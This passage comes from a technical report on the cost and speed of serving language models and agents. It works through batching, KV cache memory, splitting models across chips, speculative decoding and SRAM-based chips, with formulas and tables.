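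There is reason to doubt that operators could save much by running agents at human speed. When Pope was asked about a hypothetical slow mode for coding agents, he replied that even after a large batch has spread the weight reads across many requests, each request still needs its own arithmetic and KV cache reads, which waiting longer doesn't reduce.

Measured speeds are in about the same range. Zhu and colleagues found medians of 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token. Without that wait, Codex's median was 61. It fell from about 74 with 12,000 tokens of context to 55 with 185,000. Claude Code's speed, including the wait, hardly changed until the longest contexts. Agents in the same batch wait for the same pass, so each agent's speed also depends on the length of the others' contexts. This may be why an agent's own context has only a weak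 effect on its speed.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models contain sets of alternative weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 700 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. The amount of arithmetic for each token depends only on the weights it uses, but the hardware has to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. The critical batch size is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights.

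Pope estimated this ratio at 8 for DeepSeek, which gives a batch of two to three thousand. That looks too low, because the weight counts in the same lecture imply a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (Ham, Bae and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model that routes each token to 8 of 256 experts needs a batch of 8,192 for each expert to handle an average of 256 tokens.

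Small batches of such a model also differ from the ideal case. If tokens choose experts at random and each uses a fraction 1/s of them, a batch of b tokens needs this share of the experts, according to Erdil:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

When each token uses 8 of 256 experts, s is 32. One token uses 3% of the experts, 32 tokens use 64%, and 100 tokens use 96%. The first hundred agents therefore slow one another down, because almost every added agent makes the chip read more experts. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, a batch of 100 requires reading about 18 times as much weight data as a batch of one. Very small batches are thus fast but expensive, though a model of this size must run on several chips, and delays between them limit the speed gain.

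### Reading prompts and filling batches

Before an agent writes anything, the model has to process the prompt and build the KV cache. The prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the chip can process them together in one pass. A prompt of more than about 300 tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy without tokens from other users. In the 8-billion-weight example, the weight calculations for a 10,000-token prompt take 0.16 seconds, while writing 10,000 tokens takes 48 seconds.

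Processing prompts and writing output interfere with each other if they share a chip. During the 0.16 seconds spent on the prompt, the chip could have completed 33 passes for agents that were already writing. Large operators therefore often use separate groups of chips for the two tasks, which Ham and colleagues describe as standard practice.

Requests also arrive and finish at different times. *Inside the Trap* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which every running request gets one token per pass and waiting requests join between passes. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one train waits 20 milliseconds for the next and gets its token 20 milliseconds after that, so no request waits long for a batch to fill.

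Large batches need enough demand to fill them. By Pope's arithmetic, a batch of 2,000 produces about 128,000 tokens per second, which a popular service can sell during the day but a company running a model for its own staff probably cannot use. Demand also drops at night. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, companies that develop models can fill idle chips with training, research and work that customers have agreed to wait for. A company that hosts one or two models for itself has no such work and pays for the unused capacity. On an ordinary model with short contexts, a half-empty batch costs twice as much per token as a full one and runs the remaining agents no faster.

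### Long agent sessions

An agent calls the model again after each tool result, and each call includes the whole history. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median call added 875 new input tokens to 119,000 cached ones and produced 214 tokens of output. If the KV cache is still in memory, the chip only has to process the 875 new input tokens. Across the sessions, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, but these still made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, compared with 11.2% for output.

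Some agents can reuse less of their history. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that up to 99% of input comes from the cache in some applications, but 1% or less does in some that rearrange their context at every turn. Rearranging the context limits reuse because a cached token is useful only if everything before it is unchanged.

Keeping the cache takes up memory even while the agent isn't writing. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied more than 121 million model calls at Microsoft. In the company's Deep Research agent, the model was working for only 5.6% of the time that a session's KV cache would have to stay in memory. They estimated the cache at 26 gibibytes for the median session and 82 for the 99th-percentile session, which is more than an H100 can hold. Those sizes assume the layout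 of Llama 2 70B, because Microsoft's models are confidential. The three recent open models that Ham and colleagues examined need only about a quarter to two fifths as much memory per token, so the estimates may be several times too high.

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how agents slow down when the memory runs out. They ran Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on two H100s. With up to 15 agents at once, 99% of input came from the cache and each agent got 30 tokens per second. With 20 agents, the share from the cache fell to 17% and the speed to 17 tokens per second. With 25, the speed was 10. The software kept discarding histories that agents were about to need, and recalculating them slowed down the other agents' writing. If all the agents had been writing at once, total throughput would have fallen from about 450 tokens per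 second with 15 agents to 260 with 25, so the larger batch was slower and more expensive per token.

A cost-conscious operator therefore has to stop adding agents well before the arithmetic units are busy. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) likewise reports that the KV cache was nearly full at maximum load for most applications tested.

Erdil argued that memory capacity rarely matters on Nvidia chips. Reading all of an H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so if each agent runs faster than 41 tokens per second, the chip can't read all its memory in one pass and more capacity wouldn't help. His argument assumes that the chip reads everything it stores in every pass, which is no longer true of many agents. Sessions waiting for a tool take up memory that the chip isn't reading. Several recent models also use sparse attention, which picks out the most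 relevant earlier tokens and reads only those in full. According to Ham and colleagues, sparse attention cuts KV cache reads by a factor of 6.6 to 32 at a million tokens of context, but the full cache of 78 to 137 gigabytes must still be stored somewhere.

Ham and colleagues simulated three such models on 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips, using speeds measured on real hardware and recorded agent sessions. In the sessions with the longest contexts, the chips could serve only 253 to 339 agents at once, or about four to five per chip. That is far below the thousands that a mixture-of-experts model needs, and the layers that use most of the weights took up 58 to 74% of each pass. For these models, unlike the small one in the table, larger batches would still save a lot of money.

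Operators can free some memory by discarding cached histories that sit idle. Waits between a person's requests account for 7% of the pauses in Microsoft's Deep Research sessions but 93% of the idle time. Arya and colleagues calculated that discarding a cache after an hour without use would cut the peak memory requirement from 502 to 141 terabytes, while raising the share of calls that start without a cache only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Long pauses for human approval therefore use extra hardware capacity, because the operator must either store the agent's history in the meantime or process it again afterwards. Sending the next call to a different group of chips can also mean processing much of the history again. When a session moved within the same region, an average of 29% of its context came from the cache, compared with 89% when it stayed where it was.

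Cheaper memory would allow larger batches. Ham and colleagues propose moving the KV cache to separate devices with slower but much more plentiful memory. In their simulation, this raised the number of simultaneous agents to between 4,017 and 5,055 at about the same total power. Across all the sessions they tested, the system produced 2.1 to 6.1 times as many tokens per second for each watt of rated power. They accepted any batch size that kept 99% of the gaps between tokens below 100 milliseconds, which allows speeds as low as about 10 tokens per second. Such hardware could make it worthwhile to run agents more slowly than today, though still at about twice human reading speed.

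## Splitting a model across chips

Batching makes tokens cheaper, but no agent can run faster than the hardware reads the model's weights. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, but even if the weights fit, the chip would need 42 milliseconds to read them, so an agent with a whole chip to itself would get 24 tokens per second. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, they can read their shares at the same time, in 5 milliseconds. But the chips also have to spend time combining their results before they can start the next layer.

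For each speed, some combination of chip count and batch size has the lowest cost per token. Plotting that cost against speed gives the speed-cost frontier. An operator on the frontier can speed up an agent only by paying more per token, so how fast agents run depends largely on how steep the frontier is.

### Four times the speed for twice the cost

Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, argued that extra speed is cheap. Suppose a layer is a large square grid of weights, each chip holds a block x weights wide and x high, and b agents share the pass. With 2 bytes per number, each chip has to handle:

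network traffic = 4xb bytes

memory traffic = 2x² + 4xb bytes

arithmetic = 2x²b operations

Halving both x and b cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, but the network and memory traffic only to a quarter. If all three took equally long before, the layer now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units are idle for half of that time. The grid needs four times as many chips, each busy for a quarter as long, and they serve half as many agents, so each token uses twice as much chip time. In general, an operator who pays k times as much per token gets k² times the speed.

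The first speed gains from splitting a model can be nearly free. In Steinhardt's example, one A100 takes about 25 microseconds to multiply a grid 4,096 weights wide for a batch of 256. Four A100s need 5 microseconds for network traffic, 6 for memory and 6 for arithmetic, most of which can overlap. The layer runs about four times as fast on four times as many chips, so the cost per token hardly changes. That cost starts to rise when each chip's block of the grid becomes too small to keep its arithmetic units busy.

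Steinhardt estimated that a large A100 cluster could do each multiplication in 4 to 5 microseconds. A model like DeepMind's Chinchilla needs 160 of them in a row, which takes 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second. A follow-up forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like*, applied the same rule to a future model. It estimated that the model would normally run at 5 times a person's speed in words per minute, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, and that paying 5 times as much per calculation could raise this to 125 times.

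Steinhardt noted that delays of a few microseconds per layer would eventually stop these gains, but left the delays out of the analysis. Erdil included them, and argued that they explain why companies didn't sell language models at close to these speeds.

### What the chips exchange

A chip that holds part of a layer can calculate only part of the result. In an operation called an all-reduce, the chips add up their partial results and each receives the total. The standard splitting method, tensor parallelism, adds two all-reduces to every layer, according to *SiFAR* (2026). A model with 80 layers needs 160 for each token, one after another. Even a tiny message takes time to start and to arrive. The delay therefore depends on how often the chips synchronise as well as on how much data they send, as *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) points out.

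The time chips spend sending data to each other also depends on how the operator divides the grid. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) compared two layouts on Google's TPU v4 chips. If each chip holds a strip of the grid, the sending time stays about the same however many chips there are, so it eventually makes up most of the total as chips are added. If each chip holds a roughly square block, the sending time falls with the square root of the number of chips. Square blocks need twice as many exchanges in the layers that use them, so they are faster only above about 16 chips.

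Changing the model can remove some exchanges. Most models finish the attention step in each layer before starting the next step, but Google's PaLM runs the two in parallel, which halves the number of all-reduces. When Pope and colleagues tested a version of PaLM with the usual order, each token took 14% longer.

Other ways of dividing the work increase speed less. Giving each chip different layers doesn't speed up a single agent, because its token still has to pass through the layers in turn. For mixture-of-experts models, a better option is to give each chip different experts. Erdil calculates that this needs far less communication than cutting up every grid. *SiFAR* rates this approach less favourably, because some experts get more tokens than others and the whole batch has to wait for the busiest chip.

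### The fastest configuration

Erdil starts with a simplified formula. Let n be the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time a message takes to get from one chip to its neighbour. With square blocks, each exchange involves about √n chips, and the data has to go round them twice. As before, N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight and B the memory bandwidth. At the critical batch size, where arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights:

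time per forward pass = 2Lrt × (√n − 1) + pN / (nB)

Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges. The pass is fastest where the two effects cancel:

Lrt / √n = pN / (n²B), so n* = (pN / (B × Lrt))^(2/3)

Erdil uses 4 exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, which makes Lrt 0.32 milliseconds for Llama 3 70B. One chip would take 42.4 milliseconds to read the weights, 133 times as long, so n* is 26. The table shows the formula's results for other numbers of H100s, regardless of whether the weights fit in memory.

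| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens/s per agent | Cost per token (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.7 ms | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 194 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 102 | 59 |

Adding chips beyond 26 raises the operator's costs and slows the agent. Under Steinhardt's rule, by contrast, an operator could always pay more for a faster agent.

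The formula also gives the cost of running at top speed. The number of chips multiplied by the reading time is the same however many chips are used, and this product is the minimum cost. At n*, the exchanges take almost twice as long as the reading, so the total cost is almost three times the minimum. For Llama 3 70B it is 2.6 times the minimum, but eight chips reach two thirds of the maximum speed for only 22% more than the minimum.

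Erdil calls the threefold figure unrealistic. The formula includes the delay in starting each exchange but leaves out the time the network takes to carry the data. On real networks, running at top speed costs far more.

### Larger models are slower

When n* is large, the shortest possible time is approximately:

3 × (Lrt)^(2/3) × (pN / B)^(1/3)

Larger models also have more layers. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of N, as it roughly does across the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the first factor grows as N^(1/6) and the second as N^(1/3). Their product grows as √N, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

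Pope and colleagues had already found an approximately square-root relationship in their measurements of PaLM. Erdil reads their best times per token as 4 milliseconds for the version with 8 billion weights, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger versions. The match is good, but three sizes of one model on one type of chip aren't enough to determine the exponent very precisely. Speeds on Nvidia chips in 2024 also fit. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion version, and the fastest provider reached about 150.

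Under the same formula, doubling memory bandwidth raises the top speed by only 26%, because speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth. Groq's chips, which keep the weights in on-chip memory, have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, so they should be 2.9 times as fast. Erdil found that they were 2 to 3 times as fast as the best Nvidia provider.

Pope and colleagues also measured how much extra chip time it takes to write tokens faster. The table converts their results for writing 64 tokens into speed per agent and chip time per token.

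| Model and setting | Chips | Batch size | Tokens/s per agent | Chip-milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, cheap | 8 | 512 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| PaLM 62B, fast | 16 | 32 | 88 | 5.7 |
| PaLM 540B, cheap | 64 | 512 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| PaLM 540B, fast | 64 | 64 | 35 | 28.4 |

The smaller model ran 7 times as fast for 4.6 times the cost, and the larger one 3.3 times as fast for 2.4 times the cost. Speed rose by a larger factor than cost in both cases, but by less than the factors of 21 and 6 that Steinhardt's rule would have predicted. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because the fast settings used 8-bit weights and the cheap ones used 16-bit weights.

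### Real delays and network limits

Erdil's full model replaces the 1-microsecond hop with delays taken from Nvidia's own communication software. For n chips in m machines:

time per exchange = 6.8 + 1.2 × (√(n/m) − 1) + 10 × log₂√m microseconds

That is 9 microseconds for eight H100s in one machine and 24 microseconds for 64 H100s in eight machines. Starting each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. On a single machine, Llama 3 70B would therefore spend 320 × 13 microseconds, or 4.2 milliseconds, on fixed delays in each pass. Even with infinitely fast memory and arithmetic, it could make only 240 passes per second.

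The full model also includes a limit on how much data the network can carry. If each chip handles 100 agents and each agent's token is a list of 10,000 numbers, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to every exchange. A chip can read a weight once and use it for all its agents, but each agent adds its own results to the network traffic. To gain speed, an operator has to cut the batch below its critical size, so each reading of the weights serves fewer agents. Extra speed therefore costs more in the full model than in the simple formula.

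Erdil then searched for the best combinations of batch size and number of chips, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour. The table gives the highest speed regardless of cost, and the speed a typical customer would prefer according to a rule explained below. All figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The GPT-4 row relies on a leaked description of the model.

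| Model | Top speed (tokens/s) | Chips at top speed | Preferred speed (tokens/s) | Chips at preferred speed | Batch size at preferred speed | Cost per million tokens at preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
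| GPT-4 | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

The preferred speeds are 50 to 64% of the maximum, or 12 to 24 times as fast as a person reads non-fiction. DeepSeek-V3 uses fewer chips at its top speed than at its preferred speed because a lone agent uses only a few of its experts. Fourteen H100s cost $28 an hour and produce 774,000 tokens an hour at 215 tokens per second. A million tokens therefore cost about $36, so going from 116 to 215 tokens per second multiplies the cost by 33. Most of that increase probably comes from the last small gain in speed, since the top-speed column assumes a batch of one whatever the price.

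In one comparison with the market, the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster at its price than Erdil's full model allowed without speculative decoding. Erdil concluded that the provider must have used speculative decoding or something similar, but conceded that it might instead have had faster communication software than Nvidia's. If so, the calculated top speeds would be too low for the best-run services.

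Newer chips have raised top speed less than their specifications suggest. Without speculative decoding, Erdil calculates a top speed for Llama 3 70B of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The number of chips needed to reach top speed changed more, falling from 102 V100s to 24 H100s.

The results in the table also assume short contexts. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading the KV cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights. Splitting the cache among more chips doesn't change this cost, since twice as many chips each read for half as long. Extra speed therefore raises the total cost by a smaller proportion when the context is long, as it does on a single chip.

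### How much buyers value speed

To choose a point on the frontier, Erdil assumes that the value of a token grows with its speed s raised to some power α. Buyers then choose the speed that maximises:

s^α / price

If α is 0, they take the cheapest tokens. If α is 1, they maximise speed divided by price, or equivalently minimise the price of a token multiplied by the time it takes. This is the energy-delay product with money in place of energy, so 1% more speed is worth 1% more money. If α is 3, 1% more speed is worth 3% more money, and a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much.

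Erdil found that α had to be about 3 to match the speeds and prices on offer in 2024. However, the captions for the table of preferred speeds and for the results on weight precision give 4, while the caption for speculative decoding gives 3. At α = 4, doubling the speed is worth 16 times the price. If providers chose their speeds to suit buyers, either value means that buyers in 2024 put much more weight on speed than the energy-delay product does. But a provider with too few customers to fill its batches might have offered high speeds whatever buyers wanted.

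Even an exponent α of 3 or 4 implies only a modest price for waiting. In the earlier formula, with a price w on each second of delay and a cost c per token, the total is lowest at the speed s where 1% more speed raises c by w/(s × c) percent, so this ratio corresponds to α. An α of 3 therefore means that waiting costs the buyer three times as much as the tokens. At 116 tokens per second and $1.10 per million tokens, DeepSeek-V3 produces 46 cents' worth of tokens an hour, so waiting is priced at $1.38 an hour when α = 3 and $1.84 when α = 4.

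At $50 per million tokens and 50 tokens per second, α = 3 corresponds to valuing time at $27 an hour. Anyone paying a programmer to wait would value the time far more highly and would want a setting close to the maximum. This effect grows as tokens get cheaper. A single exponent for the whole market is not very informative about agents, because their users range from a programmer at a screen to a company that wants a report by Monday.

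Even a small preference for speed can lead a buyer to choose a point far up the frontier. In the simplified formula for Llama 3 70B, a buyer with α = 1 would choose about 12 chips and get 195 tokens per second, at 45% above the minimum cost. Raising α to 3 adds only about 25 more tokens per second. A buyer with α = 1 would also prefer both of the fast PaLM settings that Pope and colleagues measured to the cheap ones.

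### Rack-scale systems

Erdil's calculations assume H100s in machines of eight. A chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from others in the same machine but only 50 from another machine, and the preferred setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 chips, which fill almost seven machines. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 avoids these slower links by connecting 72 chips in one rack at 900 gigabytes per second. According to Erdil's delay formula, putting 64 chips in a single machine would also cut the time per exchange from 24 microseconds to 15.

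*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, calculates how the speed of the links between chips limits the speed of each agent. It considers a system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 on the way back. Sending this data both ways takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The system works on two half-batches in turn, which doubles the time per layer. Over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, this adds up to 14.8 milliseconds, so each agent gets at most 67 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second.

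Zhao and colleagues stress that the higher figure is purely theoretical. It is also based only on the time to move data. If each layer also had two fixed delays of 6.8 microseconds, the total time would double and the limit would fall to about 600 tokens per second.

Benchmarks confirm that fixed delays still matter on the new racks. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted a simple model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, each pass had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, and the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. At that bandwidth, a GB200 rack reads all 500 gigabytes of the similar Kimi K2.6 in 2.9 milliseconds, which is less than the fixed delay. The delay includes software overhead and uneven loads on the experts as well as communication.

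On these figures, smaller batches would gain little speed. With 870 agents on the rack, each with about 8,500 tokens of context, a pass would take around 9.3 milliseconds, so each agent would get 108 passes per second. An agent with the rack to itself would get at most 200, so paying for the whole rack would less than double its speed unless better software also cut the fixed delay.

Communication is often a small part of that delay at ordinary speeds. *flash-comm* (2026) profiles a typical workload in which all-reduces take 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per pass. Eliminating them would make the agent 13% faster.

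With careful engineering, companies have gone well beyond Erdil's H100 limits. Nvidia reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 4 Maverick on its Blackwell chips, with speculative decoding. A server configured for maximum throughput produces 72,000 tokens per second across all users. If the fast setting used a whole server for one user, each token would cost up to 72 times as much. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) notes that Xiaomi announced the same speed in June for a model with a trillion weights. LMSYS itself started from 288 tokens per second for a smaller model on four Blackwell chips, and describes removing delays microsecond by microsecond.

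### Limits of future hardware

*LIMINAL* (Davies et al., 2025) modelled the speeds that current and hypothetical chips could reach, with an average error of 7.6% against real systems. In the model, doubling or quadrupling today's memory bandwidth made single agents much faster, but further increases helped less and less because the chips spent more of their time synchronising. Faster arithmetic units would do almost nothing for a lone agent, because with small batches the chips used 1% or less of their arithmetic capacity.

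Synchronisation delays matter more when memory is faster. In *LIMINAL*, Davies and colleagues varied the delay for each exchange from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. With ordinary memory, 128 chips with slow exchanges were still faster than eight chips with very fast ones. With about ten times the memory bandwidth, the delay became one of the main limits on speed, and cutting it below 2.5 microseconds brought large gains. In Erdil's model, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, which helps to explain why Erdil finds speeds below 200 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B and *LIMINAL* finds speeds above 2,000.

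*RoofLang* (2026) instead identifies memory as the main limit at the fast end. In the frontiers it calculates for up to 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the top speeds depend mostly on how long the chips take to read the weights a token uses. If reading weights were the only limit, 64 chips could run DeepSeek-V3 at about 14,000 tokens per second, since each chip reads 8 terabytes per second and a token uses 37 billion one-byte weights. Nvidia and Xiaomi report speeds less than a tenth of that, so delays probably become the limit long before an operator spreads the model across all 64 chips.

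Davies and colleagues conclude that current and near-future hardware can sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second on leading models. At 10,000 tokens per second, a model with 80 layers and two exchanges between chips per layer would have 0.6 microseconds for each exchange and the work before the next one. They expect that reaching this speed will take new algorithms as well as new chips.

Their results also show that the last few percent of speed can take a lot of energy. With 4,000 tokens of context, slowing Llama 3 70B by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, let the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.1 405B, and long contexts reduced it sharply.

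## Chips and decoding methods built for speed

Changing the batch size or the number of chips moves an operator along the speed-cost frontier. To shift the frontier itself, engineers have to get more than one token out of each forward pass or make each pass faster, and companies now do both. The fastest systems of 2026 generate thousands of tokens per second for a single agent, though only with fairly small models.

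### Speculative decoding

With a small batch, a chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of each pass. Speculative decoding uses this idle capacity. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, say four, one after another. The large model then processes all four in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and calculates the probability it would have given each of them. This pass takes hardly longer than generating one token, because the chip reads the weights from memory once either way.

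Software then compares the probability p that the large model gave each drafted token with the probability q that the draft model gave it. If p is at least as high as q, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference. If it keeps all four tokens, the same pass of the large model also supplies a fifth.

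The rule makes every token exactly as likely as if the large model had written alone. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 20%, the large model gives them 30% and 40%, and the two models' probabilities match for all other tokens. The draft model proposes "cat" half the time and the software keeps 60% of those proposals, so "cat" appears 30% of the time. The software replaces the rejected proposals, which are 20% of all cases, with "dog". The draft model itself proposes "dog" in another 20% of cases, so "dog" appears 40% of the time.

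If each drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance and the draft is k tokens long:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

At 80% acceptance, drafting four tokens gives 3.36 tokens per pass of the large model, and a longer draft can't give more than 5. Drafting also takes time, so the third column below assumes that each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model.

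| Tokens drafted | Expected tokens per pass | Speed relative to no drafting | Tokens the large model processes per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.71× | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.22× | 1.23 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.80× | 1.49 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.09× | 2.08 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 2.72× | 3.48 |

The last column shows the extra arithmetic this requires. The extra arithmetic takes no additional time while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but in a batch at the critical size, drafting eight tokens at a time would double the arithmetic for each token kept. Speculative decoding therefore helps most with small, fast batches.

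Agents with long histories are an exception. Batching can't spread each read of an agent's KV cache over more tokens, but speculative decoding can, because one read serves all the drafted tokens. In the earlier example of four agents with 119,000 tokens of context each on one H100, nearly all the time is spent reading. Drafting four tokens at a time would make those agents about 2.8 times as fast and their tokens cheaper by the same factor, so even an operator who cared only about cost would do it.

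Erdil estimates smaller speedups, of 66% for Llama 3 70B and about 100% for Llama 3.1 405B. The gain is probably larger for the 405B model because a draft model of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger model's pass. At the highest speed H100s can reach, the estimated gain for the 70B model is only 24%, from 152 to 189 tokens per second. Drafting adds fixed delays, which matter more when the main pass is short.

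### Writing several tokens at once

A separate draft model takes up memory and may guess badly. Multi-token prediction instead trains the large model with a small extra module that guesses the token after the next one. DeepSeek's engineers reported that the large model accepts 85 to 90% of these guesses and that DeepSeek-V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast with the module. The formula gives a speedup of 1.85 to 1.9 for one drafted token at those rates, so the module must take very little time to run.

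Diffusion language models go further by dropping left-to-right generation. In a common version, the model starts with a block of blanks, and each pass proposes a token for every remaining blank. Software keeps the proposals with the highest confidence scores, and the next pass fills in more. Generation time depends on the number of passes, so if 16 passes fill a block of 256 tokens, each pass yields an average of 16 tokens.

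In the earlier example of an H100 running a model with 8 billion weights, a pass over 256 positions still takes 4.85 milliseconds, because 256 is below the critical size of 303. One agent would get 3,300 tokens per second, 16 times the 206 it would get from an ordinary model. But it would use nearly all the chip's arithmetic, leaving too little for the 302 other agents that could have shared each reading of the weights. Tokens would cost about 17 cents per million, 19 times as much as in a full ordinary batch.

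Diffusion also has no acceptance rule to protect quality. The model chooses the tokens in each pass independently of one another, so when "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, it may write "New Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but slow generation. The start-up Inception Labs reported in 2025 that a small diffusion model for code, Mercury Coder Mini, reached 1,109 tokens per second on H100s, about a third of the speed in the idealised example.

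### Faster software for ordinary GPUs

Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can together read 64 terabytes per second from memory. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs to read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token at 4-bit precision, so the chips could generate about 3,000 tokens per second if reading weights were the only limit. The best result Shan, Nishball and Quilici had recorded with conventional software was 256 tokens per second (*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, 2026).

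They attribute the gap to delays rather than bandwidth. Conventional software runs a forward pass as thousands of small programs called kernels. Each kernel takes time to start and finish, and passes on its results by writing them to memory. A program called TileRT compiles the whole process into one kernel that starts once and keeps running. Some parts of the chip fetch the next weights while others calculate. In one model, one of the eight GPUs only selects which earlier tokens the others should attend to.

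In the same tests, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 340 with prompts of about 8,000. It used 8-bit weights, which are twice the size of the 4-bit weights used for the best conventional result.

TileRT serves one request at a time on its eight GPUs, but uses only moderately more GPU time per token than a conventional system that is already running fast. A system of newer GB300 chips serving 12 requests at once processed 240 tokens per second per GPU and gave each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT processed 160 per GPU and gave its one user 340, so it was 2.2 times as fast for the user and took 1.5 times as much GPU time per token. Speeding up a slow system can reduce throughput much more. In another configuration from Shan and colleagues, going from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU by a factor of about 30.

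None of these tests resembles a long agent session. The same team is building a benchmark from recordings of coding agents, with a median input of 140,000 tokens, but had not yet run TileRT on it when they published in August.

Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast modes built on TileRT. Neither had to buy special hardware, and they can move GPUs between fast and ordinary service as demand changes. They give up generality, though, because engineers have to plan the single kernel around one model's architecture, and a new form of attention can invalidate much of the work. The public version of TileRT supported only two model families.

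OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Harris reports that OpenAI used its own models to write and refine the inference software, an approach that may ease the shortage of expert programmers that holds TileRT back. The mode is open to API customers and some users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. Its estimated top speed is a little over 400 tokens per second, which is within the range TileRT reached with a different model. That is more than double the speed predicted in August, when *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) still gave 200 as the expected ceiling for Blackwell.

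### Keeping the weights on the chip

GPUs store weights in stacks of memory beside the processor. SRAM, which is built into the processor from the same transistors as the logic, is far faster, but each bit takes up much more silicon and costs much more. The table compares an H100 with two chips that use SRAM as their main memory: the wafer-sized WSE-3 from Cerebras and the Groq 3 LPU, whose design Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq in December 2025.

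| | H100 | Cerebras WSE-3 | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 44 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.3 | 21,000 | 150 |
| Time to read all of it | 24 ms | 2.1 µs | 3.3 µs |
| Chips needed to hold Llama 3 70B | 2 | 4 | 280 |

On the WSE-3 and the Groq chip, reading takes almost no time, so other delays set the speed.

Adding more agents to a batch also saves very little on a chip like the WSE-3, because small batches waste very little to begin with. The formula for the critical batch size gives 303 for an H100 but only 0.7 for a WSE-3, so a single agent is enough to keep the wafer's arithmetic units as busy as its memory.

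#### Cerebras wafers

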